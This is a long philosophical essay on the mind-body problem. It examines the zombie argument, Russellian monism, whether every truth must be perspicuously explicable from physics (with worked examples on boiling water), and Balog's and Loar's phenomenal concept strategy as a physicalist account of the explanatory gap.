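Russellian monists believe that consciousness depends on these underlying properties. Bertrand Russell and Arthur Eddington defended the idea in the 1920s. Goff illustrates it in *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?* by supposing that hunger always goes with stimulation of a certain part of the hypothalamus. Neuroscience describes this brain state by its causes, its effects and its chemical parts. Chemistry and physics in turn describe those parts by what they do. Russellian monists propose that the state also has an intrinsic nature, which is the feeling of hunger. On this view, the feeling has a causal role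 when the brain state makes someone look for food, because the feeling is the intrinsic nature of that state.

Whether this is a kind of physicalism depends on what "physical" means. The state is physical in the sense that neuroscientific terms refer to it, but not in the sense that science reveals its whole nature. Chalmers allows that Russellian monism may count as physicalism, though a kind many physicalists would not want. Balog stipulates that fundamental physical properties are neither mental nor "proto-mental" (not themselves mental, but making up mental properties), so she counts it as a rival to physicalism. On her usage, both alternatives in Chalmers's conclusion are incompatible with physicalism.

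Balog finds it controversial to claim, as Russellian monists do, that physics leaves out the intrinsic nature of things. She also thinks it is at least as hard to see how the experiences of tiny entities could combine into a human experience as to see how a brain could produce one. Frankish complains that the view scatters phenomenal properties throughout nature. Goff replies that this is true only of panpsychist versions, and that a Russellian monist can restrict consciousness to the creatures we already thought had it. These objections do not complete the argument for dualism, because if Russellian monism is coherent, the conceivability of zombies is not enough to refute it.

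### Necessities that reason alone cannot discover

Many physicalists accept that zombies are ideally conceivable but deny the revised link. They hold that P necessitates Q, although nobody could work this out a priori. "Water is H2O" is also necessary and can't be worked out a priori, but it is false at the XYZ world considered as actual. On these physicalists' view, "if P, then Q" is true at every world, whether considered as actual or as counterfactual. Chalmers calls such a truth a strong necessity and argues that there are no other strong necessities.

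One candidate is the existence of an all-knowing god who exists in every possible world but whose existence nobody can prove a priori. "There is no all-knowing god" would then be conceivable but true in no possible world. Chalmers rejects this view and argues that it would not help physicalists anyway. Given P, such a god would have to exist but would still not be physical, so a necessary connection of this kind is compatible with dualism.

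A second candidate for a strong necessity is the view that the laws of nature could not have been different. On the more common version of this view, nothing would count as mass unless it obeyed the actual laws. Other worlds could still contain schmass, a property like mass that obeys different laws, so on this version the laws are not strong necessities. They would be strong necessities if no possible world contained fundamental properties or laws other than ours, but Chalmers sees no good reason to believe this.

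The continuum hypothesis, a mathematical claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is a harder case. It may be true or false without even an ideal reasoner being able to tell which. Chalmers replies that the hypothesis may have no definite truth value, and that we don't know what an ideal reasoner could establish. He adds that the example threatens only the link from negative conceivability to possibility, because nobody can clearly conceive of a situation in which a mathematical truth of this kind is false. He thinks zombies are positively conceivable as well.

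These replies give the link less support than one might expect, because Chalmers uses the link itself as a reason to reject two of the examples, the god and the strongest view of laws. That will not persuade anyone who doubts the link. Chalmers admits that some of the hard cases remain unclear without an independent argument.

Chalmers's argument of that kind concerns what possible worlds are for. Philosophers use them to analyse what people believe, how they reason and what they mean when they talk about what might have happened. Chalmers argues that worlds corresponding to every coherent hypothesis, evaluated in the two ways described above, serve all these purposes and also account for Kripke's examples. A smaller set of "really" possible worlds would serve no further purpose. He adds that if there were such a set, it would be unclear why conceivability should be any guide to it, or why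 there should not be just one possible world, "or 37". A physicalist can answer that the evidence for physicalism is a reason to believe in the smaller set. Chalmers grants that such reasons "count for something", but wants an account of this further kind of possibility that does not rely on them.

Marton and Sturgeon have raised another difficulty. It seems conceivable that physicalism is true, and so that P necessitates Q. By the link, it is then possible that P necessitates Q. In the standard logic of necessity, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, so P does necessitate Q. But the same link, applied to zombies, implies that P does not necessitate Q. Chalmers replies that physicalism about consciousness is conceivable only at first sight, and that ideal reflection would rule it out. This removes the contradiction, but it means that physicalists, besides being mistaken about the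 world, have missed something they could have discovered by reasoning. Balog later made Marton and Sturgeon's difficulty her main objection, arguing that purely physical beings with experiences, whom she calls "illuminati", are conceivable too.

### A zombie's argument against physicalism

Earlier, Balog (1999), in *Conceivability, Possibility, and the Mind-Body Problem*, had tried to use zombies to argue against the zombie argument. If the zombie argument is sound, there could be a world that is physically just like ours and contains nothing else. Physicalism would be true in that world, but Chalmers's zombie twin there would argue, in the same words as Chalmers, that it is false.

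When the twin says "pain", he cannot mean what Chalmers means, since there is no pain in his world. Balog marks his concepts with a sign, which I'll write here as an asterisk: he talks about pain\*, and where Chalmers has Q, he has Q\*. His argument is then:

1. P and not Q\* is conceivable.
2. If P and not Q\* is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If Q\* is true and P and not Q\* is possible, physicalism is false.
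4. Q\* is true.
5. Therefore, physicalism is false.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is false in the zombie world, so one of its premises must be false there. To find out which, Balog makes three assumptions. First, the twin has thoughts, and they match Chalmers's except where phenomenal concepts are involved. Second, the twin's concept pain\* refers to a physical state, presumably the brain state he is in when he says he is in pain. Third, whether a thought is a priori depends only on the role its concepts play in reasoning.

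Given the second assumption, Q\* is true, because the twin's brain is in the relevant state whenever Chalmers is in pain. Given the third assumption, the twin can conceive of P and not Q\*, because his concept pain\* has no more connection with physical concepts than Chalmers's concept of pain has, so he cannot deduce Q\* from P. The third premise follows from what physicalism means, so the link is the only premise left to reject. Chalmers and his twin support the link with the same general principle, so if it fails for the twin, Chalmers cannot rely on it either. The 1999 paper applies this reasoning to a closely related premise, that if physicalism is true then every truth follows a priori from P.

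Chalmers replies that Q\* is false. If the zombies debated whether anyone was conscious, he says, those who answered no would be right. Balog answers that those zombies would be denying that pain\* exists, not that pain does, and that pain\* does exist. A zombie who reports a headache\* takes an aspirin, and his friends explain his behaviour by the headache\*. On most theories of reference, his word refers to the brain state that regularly accompanies its use. This is a reasonable answer, but Chalmers does not think that those theories cover phenomenal concepts. In his view, people refer to their experiences by being directly acquainted with them, and zombies have no such acquaintance.

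Shelly Kagan objected that if pain\* is a brain state, P already includes Q\*, and an ideal zombie reasoner would notice this. Balog replies that the zombie does not think of pain\* as a brain state, so reasoning about P will not lead him to Q\*.

Others may deny that zombies can think at all. John Searle holds that every mental state must be at least potentially conscious. Balog's second example avoids this objection. It involves yogis who have ordinary experiences and can also detect a certain state of their own brains, which they call "flurg". They do not know how they detect it, it does not feel like anything to them, and they do not think of it as a brain state. They cannot deduce from P that someone has a flurg, so they could argue that flurgs are not physical. They would be wrong, because a flurg is a brain state by stipulation.

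Given his treatment of similar cases, Chalmers would probably reply that the primary intension of "flurg" picks out whatever causes the yogi to apply the word, and that this is a different state in some worlds. "P, but nobody has a flurg" could then be primarily possible without threatening physicalism. But Balog stipulates that the concept refers directly, without any such description, so Chalmers would have to deny that such a concept is possible.

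Balog later conceded that her parallel does not refute the version of the zombie argument that uses positive conceivability. In *Illuminati, zombies and metaphysical gridlock*, she remarks that no yogi would find the argument about flurgs convincing. The yogis can refer to flurgs but don't grasp what they are, whereas someone with toothache grasps it through the throbbing itself. On her understanding, a person can positively conceive of a situation only if she grasps all the properties involved. Zombies don't grasp pain\* in this way, so the first premise of their argument is false if it means positive conceivability. The parallel counts only against the link from negative conceivability to possibility, and only if pain\* refers to something.

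### Which kinds of radical realism remain

If the link holds and zombies are conceivable in the required sense, the arguments refute physicalism as Balog defines it, but they do not show that people have souls. Descartes argued that he could conceive of existing without his body and was therefore distinct from it. Chalmers thinks his own method cannot support this argument. "I am not this body" may be primarily possible, but Descartes's conclusion requires it to be secondarily possible, and there is no obvious way to infer the second from the first in this case.

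The remaining options are Russellian monism and some form of dualism. Property dualists, who accept non-physical properties but not non-physical substances, usually posit laws of nature that connect these properties with brains. Zombies are then impossible under the actual laws but could have existed under different ones. Property dualists must also say whether the non-physical properties have physical effects. Interactionists hold that they affect the body, while epiphenomenalists hold that they have no physical effects, so a pain never makes anyone say "ouch". On a third view, actions have both a sufficient physical cause and a mental one. The gap arguments do not favour any of these positions over the others, and Chalmers sees some promise in interactionism, epiphenomenalism and Russellian monism.

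The choice depends largely on causal closure, the thesis that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. Balog thinks the evidence for closure makes interactionism unpromising, and she finds epiphenomenalism too implausible to take seriously, so she considers the view with two sufficient causes the best form of dualism. Goff replies that philosophers often assert closure but rarely defend it. Following Papineau, he argues that the conservation of energy does not establish closure, because a mental force could exist as long as it returned any energy it took. He also points out that Russellian monists can accept closure, since on their view the feeling of hunger is part of the physical cause.

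## The principle that every truth is perspicuously explicable

The explicability principle is claim (2) of the four that cannot all be true. Balog states it as the premise "that all truths should be perspicuously explicable from the fundamental truths". An explanation is perspicuous if it leaves no explanatory gap, so that someone who fully understood it would not need to ask further why the explained fact holds. Balog (2012), in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, treats this link as true by definition. So anyone who thinks there is an explanatory gap between P and Q already thinks that P does not perspicuously explain Q. The principle adds the requirement that every truth be perspicuously explicable.

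The explanation need not be one that an actual person could follow. Nobody could keep a complete description of even a cup of tea in mind, so the test is whether someone with unlimited memory and reasoning power would have any questions left. The word "should" is also somewhat ambiguous. It might express the sensible rule that inquirers look for perspicuous explanations everywhere, but someone can follow that rule without believing that there is always one to find. A gap argument needs the stronger claim that every truth has such an explanation.

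Under the principle, fundamental truths explain other truths but may have no explanation themselves, so a dualist can accept it. If the laws connecting brains with experiences are fundamental, those laws and P together may explain why Anna is in pain.

### From molecules to boiling water

Water is the standard example of a perspicuous explanation. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, describe in general terms how someone could derive truths about it from physics, and the steps below fill in the details for one case. Suppose that a pan of water is boiling on a stove at sea level. (The usual example is that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius, but that is awkward, because the Celsius scale originally took the boiling point of water as one of its fixed points.)

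1. P gives the position, motion, mass and charge of every particle in the region of the pan, together with the laws. A perfect reasoner can calculate that the particles there stay together in small groups, each with one oxygen nucleus and two hydrogen nuclei. This step uses only the concepts of physics, plus the assumption that particles bound together in this way make up a molecule.
2. The laws imply that these molecules attract one another, since each is slightly negative at its oxygen end and slightly positive at its hydrogen ends. As the stove makes them move faster, more of them break away from their neighbours. Once the vapour in a small cavity pushes outwards as hard as the surroundings push inwards, the cavity grows instead of collapsing, then rises and bursts. At sea level this happens at about 373 kelvin. The reasoner now has a large-scale description, still in the language of physics,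 of a dense, flowing body of H2O in which cavities of H2O vapour keep forming and escaping at the top.
3. Here an everyday concept comes in. Anyone who has the concept of boiling can recognise this as a description of something boiling, so the H2O in the pan is boiling.
4. The reasoner also needs an identity. She works out that H2O fills the lakes and seas, falls as rain and looks clear, and that these are the lakes and seas of her own planet. If she has the concept of water, she can conclude that water is H2O.
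5. She puts the identity together with the result of step 3 and concludes that the water in the pan is boiling.

She needs more than P for step 4. A complete description of the universe might include another planet with XYZ in its seas, so Chalmers and Jackson add locating information to specify where she is. They also add a statement that nothing exists beyond what the description implies, to rule out a second, nonphysical substance that does everything water does. Because people recognise water partly by how it looks and feels, they add all the phenomenal truths as well.

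Chalmers and Jackson argue that the enlarged description, which includes the phenomenal truths, a priori entails ordinary truths about water, gold, living things and so on. They do not argue that P entails these ordinary truths without the phenomenal ones. On their account, scientists explained heat and colour by setting aside how these feel and look and explaining the rest. Balog similarly makes an exception for water's appearance, such as the way its surface shines in a storm, though she does not press the point.

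The derivation does not depend on a definition of boiling or water. Chalmers and Jackson illustrate this with Edmund Gettier's counterexample to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and he infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet he does not seem to *know* that it is true. Readers can judge this from the description alone, even though philosophers had tried for forty years without agreeing on a definition of knowledge.

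With pain, the reasoner can complete steps 1 and 2. She can calculate what every neuron in Anna's brain does and how Anna will behave. But if claim (1) is right, nothing corresponds to step 3, because a person with the concept of pain could not recognise any such description, by reasoning alone, as a description of someone in pain.

### What physicalism requires

It is easy to slide from physicalism to the explicability principle, because several other claims lie close to both.

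| Claim | What it means for P and Q | Does it guarantee a perspicuous explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitation | P could not be true while Q was false | No, since nobody may be able to see why |
| A priori entailment | Someone who knew P could work out Q by reasoning alone | Not always, since some entailments explain nothing |
| Grounding | Q holds in virtue of P | No, since it may be unclear why P has this result |
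| Principle of sufficient reason | There is a reason for Q, and also for P | No, since the reason may be obscure |
| Ordinary scientific reduction | There is good evidence that the state Q describes is a physical state | Philosophers disagree |

If P perspicuously explains Q, then P presumably necessitates Q. If P could have been true without Q, one could still ask why Q is true in our world. Necessitation guarantees a perspicuous explanation only if an ideal reasoner would see every necessity, which the link between conceivability and possibility is supposed to establish.

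Physicalism requires that physical facts necessitate mental facts. Balog (2005), in *Ontological Novelty, Emergence, and the Mind-Body Problem*, says all physicalists accept this requirement. She distinguishes it from what she calls the A Priori Entailment Thesis, on which the connection must also be a priori. She calls the thesis "powerful and quite controversial" and rejects it. Necessitation is not quite enough for physicalism, because fundamental mental properties might accompany physical ones in every possible world. To exclude these, a physicalist has to add that people are in pain in virtue of their physical properties. This is still a claim about how pain comes to exist, not about whether anyone can understand it.

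Kripke's example of water and H2O shows that necessitation can hold without a priori entailment. The reverse also seems possible. It is plausibly a priori that if a fluid called caloric causes our sensations of heat, then heat is caloric. On Kripke's view this conditional is not necessary, since caloric would not be heat even in a world where it caused those sensations. A priori entailment is also not always explanatory. "It is Tuesday and it is raining" entails "it is Tuesday", but the conjunction does not explain why it is Tuesday.

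Metaphysicians say that one fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first. For instance, a chess player has lost because her king is in checkmate. Many philosophers consider grounding a kind of explanation. *Grounding Physicalism and the Explanatory Gap* (2018) accepts this but argues that physicalism formulated in terms of grounding still leaves an explanatory gap. This seems right, because someone who learns that neural activity grounds pain may be no closer to seeing why it does.

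According to Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason, there is a reason for every truth, including the fundamental truths, which the explicability principle allows to be brute. Neither principle implies the other, since a sufficient reason need not satisfy an inquirer. Scientists identified genes with DNA because the evidence supported the identity, not because they had derived it from particle physics. Chalmers and Jackson grant this and claim only that it could be derived in principle.

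So physicalism does not commit anyone to the explicability principle. Levine accepts a gap without inferring dualism from it, and *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'* lists Colin McGinn and Scott Sturgeon as doing the same.

### Past successes and brute connections

One reason to accept the principle is that explanations of this kind have succeeded so often. Balog herself finds it very plausible that physical laws and initial conditions are enough in principle to explain stars, planets, oceans and at least single-celled animals, and she thinks most dualists agree. If everything else about the natural world turns out to be explicable, it would be strange if pain were not.

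Chalmers and Jackson support this with a thought experiment about a supercomputer that stores P and is connected to a virtual reality device that can give its user any experience anyone has ever had. A user who began with no opinions about the world could focus on any region and find out what is there, how it behaves and what it looks like. She could then decide whether it is water. She could be wrong only if there were a possibility in which everything had the same composition, behaviour, distribution and appearance but the stuff was not water. Chalmers and Jackson do not think there is one, and it is hard to suggest a candidate.

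But the machine supplies phenomenal truths directly, by giving its user the experiences, so the example cannot show that anything explains them. Chalmers and Jackson intend their argument about water to be neutral on whether anything does. Balog could accept the whole argument and conclude that phenomenal truths are the one exception to the principle. The earlier successes all explained structure and behaviour. If claim (1) is right, explaining pain involves more than that, and those successes are weaker evidence for the principle than they look.

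Chalmers and Jackson also argue that an exception would be very odd. Suppose that pain is C-fibre firing but that nobody could derive this identity even in principle. A neuroscientist would infer it from observing that pain and C-fibre firing go together, and could then use it to explain why a particular patient is in pain. A property dualist could infer a law from the same observations and use it to give much the same explanation. The two would disagree about what exists, but each would rely on physical truths plus a connecting principle that nothing explains. Chalmers and Jackson suggest that a fundamental law is an unexplained regularity of this sort, in which case the supposed identity would really be a law.

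The comparison with dualism shows that physicalists who accept the gap cannot claim to have explained pain in the way chemists have explained water. The suggestion about laws is less convincing, because a law connects two properties, and someone who identifies pain with C-fibre firing says there is only one.

### Block and Stalnaker on whether anyone could derive truths about water

Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, attack the example this case depends on by denying that microphysical truths a priori entail truths about water or life. If they are right, the lack of an a priori derivation for pain would not be an objection to physicalism or prevent scientists from explaining pain, since water is obviously physical and scientists have obviously explained it.

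In one of their examples, a woman who does not know that water has molecules reads a complete physical theory and a microphysical description of boiling water. They say she cannot deduce that the description is about boiling, because for all she knows the stuff around her is something else. Chalmers and Jackson answer that she lacks only locating information, which their base includes. Another example is "ghost heat", a non-physical substance that does everything molecular motion does, at the same time. P is compatible with ghost heat, so it does not entail that heat is molecular motion. Chalmers and Jackson answer that the statement that nothing else exists rules out ghost heat.

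Block and Stalnaker also appeal to simplicity. In a passage that Wolfgang Schwarz quotes, they say that the view that heat and molecular kinetic energy are two things is false but "not contradictory or conceptually incoherent". Scientists reject this view because it is needlessly complicated. Schwarz contrasts this with David Lewis's view that the scientific theories usually entail such identities by themselves. Chalmers and Jackson agree that scientists use simplicity to discover what the world is like, but argue that someone who already had the full description of the world, including the statement that there is nothing else, would not need to appeal to simplicity.

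The most serious objection is that our judgements about such cases may draw on things we have learnt. People can judge without investigation that if H2O fills the lakes then water is H2O, but they may be relying on a background belief that the world is fairly simple, or that it contains natural kinds. If so, these judgements are not a priori. Chalmers and Jackson reply that people can also apply their concepts to descriptions of worlds where the background belief is false. Given a description of a chaotic world in which the liquid varies from lake to lake without any pattern, we can still consider what, if anything, would count as water there. The belief that the world is simple cannot justify our answer, because the description contradicts it. When a description implies that the world is simple, we can learn this from the description.

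This is a good reply if the objection is about particular beliefs, but it is less clear that it deals with habits of classification that people pick up along with scientific culture. When mineralogists found that two different minerals went by the name "jade", speakers decided that there were two kinds of jade. Chalmers and Jackson think such decisions usually bring out conditions that were already part of the concept, though they allow that sometimes a concept is indeterminate and people have to refine it. *Blocking the A Priori Passage* argues that a reasoner needs principles linking the microphysical level to the macroscopic one, and that Chalmers and Jackson cannot account for these without making their position trivial. If having the concept of water includes whatever it takes to classify every possible liquid correctly, then of course anyone who has it can derive the truths about water,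 but this tells us little about how physics explains them.

Even if Block and Stalnaker are right about a priori entailment, the explicability principle can do without it. Balog makes this point using a later version of Levine's argument. Once people know how H2O behaves, it hardly makes sense to suggest that water is something further that merely accompanies H2O. Even if there were also ghost water, the word "water" would apply to both it and H2O. But however much one knows about the brain, it makes perfect sense to suggest that pain merely accompanies a certain brain state. This contrast does not depend on any theory of how people derive truths about water. So even philosophers who agree with Block and Stalnaker must admit that physics explains water in some sense in which it does not explain pain.

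### Whether identities need explaining

Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, doubts that deriving an identity a priori explains anything that is left unexplained when we can't derive it. He argues that it makes no sense to ask why an identity holds. We can ask why Mark Twain had two names, but not why he was Samuel Clemens, because he could not have been anyone else. We can also have good reason to believe an identity without deriving it a priori. People learnt by observation that water expands when it freezes, and the discovery that H2O does the same is good evidence that water is H2O, whether or not expansion is part of the concept of water. And once we accept that pain is C-fibre firing, we can explain why pain makes people pull their hands away by showing that C-fibre firing does.

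Papineau also considers the possibility that C-fibre firing realises pain without being identical to it, as many physicalists believe. In that case, we would need to explain why C-fibre firing realises pain. But it would be enough to discover empirically that pain is the state of having *some* state with a certain causal role, and then to show that C-fibre firing has that role. The causal role would not need to be part of the concept of pain.

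Chalmers and Jackson think that philosophers who say identities need no explanation have confused two issues. Perhaps nothing *makes* Twain identical to Clemens, but the truth that they are identical still follows from other truths. Someone who knew that Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and published it as "Mark Twain", and that our use of the name goes back to him, could deduce that he was Twain. If a sceptic accepted all this and still insisted that there was no such person as Twain, we would think he was using the name oddly, not that he disagreed with us about history. An identity between pain and a brain state would be unusual because it would not follow from other truths.

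Levine's contrast between heat and pain also raises a difficulty for Papineau. If water is H2O and pain is C-fibre firing, both identities are equally necessary. Yet people keep asking why there is pain when C-fibres fire, even though they stop asking why there is water where there is H2O, so an identity is evidently not enough to end such questions. Levine concluded that this difference makes psychophysical identities hard to believe.

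Papineau agrees that people react differently, but he rejects Levine's view that they first accept that pain is C-fibre firing and then notice that something is unexplained. He thinks they keep wondering how one produces the other because they never fully accept that the two are identical. He points out that even materialists say brain processes "generate" or "give rise to" experiences, though nobody says that H2O gives rise to water. Materialists also find zombies possible at first sight, whereas anyone who knows that "Cicero" and "Tully" are names for the same Roman finds it absurd to suppose that Cicero might have existed without Tully.

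This diagnosis is hard to test. We would need to ask people who completely believe that pain is a brain state whether anything still puzzles them. If, as Papineau suspects, the dualist intuition has its source deep in human psychology and will outlast the arguments against it, there may be no such people. Still, he has shown that a question can persist even when no explanation is missing. A careful defender of the explicability principle should therefore say that a perspicuous explanation leaves no question for someone who really believes everything in it. Papineau can accept this version of the principle and reject claim (1).

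### Schaffer on atoms and molecules

Block and Stalnaker's objections mostly concern the use of everyday concepts in steps 3 and 4 of the derivation. Schaffer (2017), in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, objects to a seemingly harmless move in step 1, from two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom to an H2O molecule. Some metaphysicians hold that nothing ever composes anything, so there are only particles in various arrangements and no molecules, pans or people. Hardly anyone believes this, but it is difficult to refute by reasoning alone. It therefore seems conceivable that the three atoms are bonded in the usual way and that no molecule exists. If the conceivability of zombies reveals a gap between brains and experiences, this should reveal one between atoms and molecules.

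On his website, Schaffer concludes that explanatory gaps are everywhere and that grounding principles bridge them. To explain a molecule, for example, one needs both the atoms and a principle about when things compose something further. Philosophers call such principles laws of metaphysics. Tahko (2024), in *Laws of Metaphysics for Essentialists*, compares them with laws of nature and gives the example that if Socrates exists, then so does the set whose only member is Socrates. According to *Lightweight and Heavyweight*, Schaffer is a physicalist who accepts the gap between physical and phenomenal truths but does not need a special theory of phenomenal concepts, because he does not think the gap is special. Sassarini, in *No Ground to Bridge the Gap*, describes Schaffer as arguing that there is a gap of the same kind wherever something less fundamental depends on something more fundamental.

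If Schaffer is right, P does not perspicuously explain even a glass of water. But a defender of the principle can add laws of composition to the fundamental truths. Chalmers and Jackson already allow something similar when they say that anyone who doubts whether a thing's mass is a priori the sum of the masses of its parts may build the relevant principle into P.

A physicalist might then try to add a law that links brain states with experiences. Such a law would be very different from a law of composition. One general principle of composition might cover molecules, pans and planets alike without specifying what any of them is like, whereas a psychophysical law would apply only to a few highly organised systems and would have to specify which feeling goes with which state. It also seems to matter much more whether someone is in pain than whether three bonded atoms count as a further object.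 Schaffer may have shown that there are other gaps, but the one between brains and experiences still looks the most serious.

A physicalist who relies on psychophysical laws of metaphysics also comes close to property dualism. The physicalist could insist that pain is nothing over and above the brain state, while the dualist says that they are distinct. But Balog remarks that if the dualist's laws were necessary too, it would be difficult to say what this difference amounts to.

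### Truths that do not fit

Some truths pose a problem for the principle whatever one thinks about consciousness. P does not imply "I am David Chalmers", for example. Papineau adds "today is Tuesday", and notes that nobody feels that the missing implication leaves anything mysterious. The principle is therefore false as it stands, unless facts about who one is and what time it is are fundamental. One can revise it by exempting such truths or, like Chalmers and Jackson, by adding this information to the base.

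The generalisation "all living things contain DNA", like "there are no ghosts", follows from P only if we add that P is the whole story. Block and Stalnaker object that this addition is not a claim of microphysics. Chalmers and Jackson agree but see no problem, since they never said that it was. It is still an open question whether the addition is a fundamental truth, and some metaphysicians would like to keep negation and generality out of the fundamental facts. *The Fundamental Facts Can Be Logically Simple* (2024) defends a view of this kind, but its strategy does not work if fundamental facts ground the others. Balog avoids the issue by considering only positive truths.

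What someone can derive using a name may depend on how she thinks of the thing named. In an example from Chalmers and Jackson, the astronomer Leverrier uses "Neptune" for whatever planet disturbs the orbit of Uranus, while his wife uses it for whatever her husband is looking for. He can deduce which planet is Neptune from a description of the solar system, but she also needs to know about his intentions.

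Mathematical truths create a different problem. "Seven is prime" follows a priori from P, but only because it is a priori and so follows from everything. No facts about particles explain why seven is prime. If there are mathematical truths, either some of them are fundamental or the principle does not apply to them.

Moral truths are more like phenomenal ones. Someone who knew everything about the causes and effects of a cruel act could apparently still wonder whether it was wrong. Some philosophers look for an analysis of "wrong" that would settle the question. Others identify wrongness with a natural property, as chemists identified water with H2O, and others take moral truths to be fundamental. Error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie, conclude that nothing is wrong. These responses correspond closely to the main positions on consciousness. Chalmers and Jackson are inclined to think that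 their base entails every truth, but they do not argue that it entails moral truths. If a philosopher believes that cruelty is wrong, cannot derive this from physics, and sees no need to add anything to the world as a result, they already have a reason to doubt the explicability principle.

### How weak the principle can be

A single instance of the principle is enough to get a contradiction with physicalism and realism. One such instance is that if Anna is in pain, the fundamental truths perspicuously explain why. But anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion can deny the instance, and it is hard to see what could support it except a more general principle.

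A more plausible general version would leave out mathematics, morality and the thinker's own place in the world. On this version, the fundamental truths, including any general laws of composition, perspicuously explain every positive truth about what things in nature are like. It is not stated in terms of a priori derivation, so it could be true even if Block and Stalnaker are right about water. It still conflicts with physicalism if there are phenomenal truths and claim (1) is correct.

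Balog can accept the similar-sounding principle that every *fact* is perspicuously explicable under some description. She argues that whether one fact perspicuously explains another may depend on the concepts one uses to think about them. Suppose again that pain is C-fibre firing. P then perspicuously explains why Anna's C-fibres are firing, which is the same fact as her being in pain. So this fact has a perspicuous explanation, although someone who thinks of it as pain will not find the explanation perspicuous. But if "Anna is in pain" and "Anna's C-fibres are firing" count as different truths about the same fact, Balog has to deny that every *truth* is perspicuously explicable.

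She also argues that the anti-physicalist's linking premises are a priori if true, so they are false if we can even conceive of a wholly physical world that violates them. This would not refute a still weaker version of the principle, on which the lack of a perspicuous explanation is only evidence that physicalism and the supposed truth are not both true. The success of past explanations supports this version better than it supports an exceptionless rule, and an occasional exception would not make it false. It is probably the weakest version that should still worry a physicalist who believes in phenomenal properties. To answer it, the physicalist would need some reason to expect a gap even if pain is physical. The usual proposal is that the gap arises from the concepts people use to think about their own experiences.

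## Phenomenal concepts as a physicalist explanation of the gaps

A phenomenal concept is one that a person applies to an experience in introspection, in terms of what the experience is like. Someone with a headache can think of it as the thing that aspirin relieves, but she uses a phenomenal concept when she attends to it and thinks of it as *this* feeling. Physicalists who follow what Daniel Stoljar called the phenomenal concept strategy accept that the gaps exist and argue that they come from the peculiar nature of these concepts. If they are right, there would be a gap even if headaches were just brain states.

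### Loar's idea

The strategy goes back to Brian Loar's "Phenomenal States" (1990). Loar started from recognitional concepts, which let a person recognise something as "one of those" without any theory about it. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, gives the example of a hiker who recognises a kind of cactus on sight and a botanist who thinks of the same kind in theoretical terms. The hiker could learn the botanist's theory and still not realise that it is about the plant in front of him.

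This example does not yet help a physicalist. The hiker picks out the cactus by a further property, such as how it looks to him, so the example involves two properties as well as two concepts. A dualist could say that people similarly pick out a brain state by a further, non-physical property, namely how it feels. Loar answered that a phenomenal concept picks out a feeling by means of that very feeling. On this view, there is only one property, which could be physical, and people have two unconnected ways of thinking about it.

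Other physicalists compare phenomenal concepts to indexicals such as "I" and "now". Chalmers objects that only Mary can wonder which brain state *this* one is, whereas anyone with complete physical knowledge could share her ignorance of what it is like for her to see red.

### Balog's constitutional account

Balog develops Loar's idea by proposing that a direct thought about a present feeling contains the feeling. When a man attends to his giddiness and thinks "I feel like *this*", the giddiness is part of the concept he applies, and the concept refers to giddiness at least partly because it contains an instance of it. Balog means "part" in the sense that nobody could use the concept in this way without having the experience, not in a spatial sense. Goff, in *Real Acquaintance and Physicalism*, compares the account to the way a word in quotation marks forms an expression that refers to the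 word by containing it.

Most concepts do not work like this. The concept of an atom in a sense contains atoms, because brains are made of them, but that is not why it refers to them. People can also use phenomenal concepts without having the experience they refer to. A patient can tell her dentist that she is not in pain, and someone who sees a stranger stub his toe can think "that hurts" without feeling pain. Balog calls the concepts in these thoughts indirect and holds that they depend on the direct ones.

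The account leaves open whether the experience inside the concept is physical. Chalmers, a dualist, has defended a version of it himself.

### From one feeling to three gaps

Suppose that giddiness is a brain state, B, and that Tom has just stepped off a fairground ride.

1. Tom's brain is in state B, so he feels giddy.
2. He attends to the feeling and forms a concept that contains this instance of B.
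3. The concept refers to B because it contains B. It does not pick B out by its location, causes or effects, and in this sense it is direct.
4. Using the concept involves being in B, so there is something it is like to use it. Tom therefore thinks of giddiness in terms of what giddiness is like. Balog calls this a "substantial" grasp of the feeling.

The conceptual gap arises because the concept is direct. No physical or functional description entails, by meaning alone, that Tom's concept applies, so he can find no contradiction in "P, but nobody feels giddy". As Carruthers and Veillet put it in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, however much physical information people have, they can always think that it might all be true while *this* feeling was absent or different. But if giddiness is B, there is no possible world in which B occurs without the feeling.

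The account also implies an epistemic gap. A scientist who has never felt giddy may know everything about B, but she cannot form Tom's direct concept, because she has no instance of B to put in it. When she first goes on the ride, she will gain a new way of thinking about a state she already knew about. As Goff describes the strategy, the same thing happens to Mary when she sees red. Tom has the concept, but he still can't deduce from P that he is giddy.

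Balog also uses the account to explain why giddiness leaves an explanatory gap and water does not. People know water mainly through what it does, which chemists can explain. Tom's grasp of giddiness does not depend on information about what B does, so he can still ask why B feels like this however much he learns about its causes and effects.

This may make the gap an accident of human wiring. In *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*, Yetter-Chappell describes an agent who knows all the general physical truths, has phenomenal concepts, and has a brain that lets her immediately work out which feelings go with which physical states. Yetter-Chappell argues that the agent knows these pairings a priori. If so, an ideal reasoner would face no gap. A physicalist could answer that a disposition to pass from one belief to another does not by itself provide a reason for the second. A child born with a firm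 and correct belief about the height of Everest, for example, would not have worked it out a priori. But in her 1999 paper Balog assumed that whether a thought is a priori depends only on the role its concepts play in reasoning. On that assumption, Balog would probably have to say that the agent's concepts are different from ours.

### Explaining the gap without closing it

None of this explains to Tom why B feels giddy. Balog says explicitly that the strategy explains why there is a gap but is not meant to close it. It offers "the next best thing" to a perspicuous explanation of the feeling, which is an explanation of why people can't have one.

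The account therefore counts against the explicability principle. In a wholly physical world where Tom's concept works as described, "Tom feels giddy" would be true, but the fundamental truths, all of them physical, would not perspicuously explain why he feels giddy. If such a world is conceivable, the principle is false, since it is supposed to be a priori. Balog doesn't have to reject similar principles about water or mountains, because phenomenal concepts may be the only ones that create an exception.

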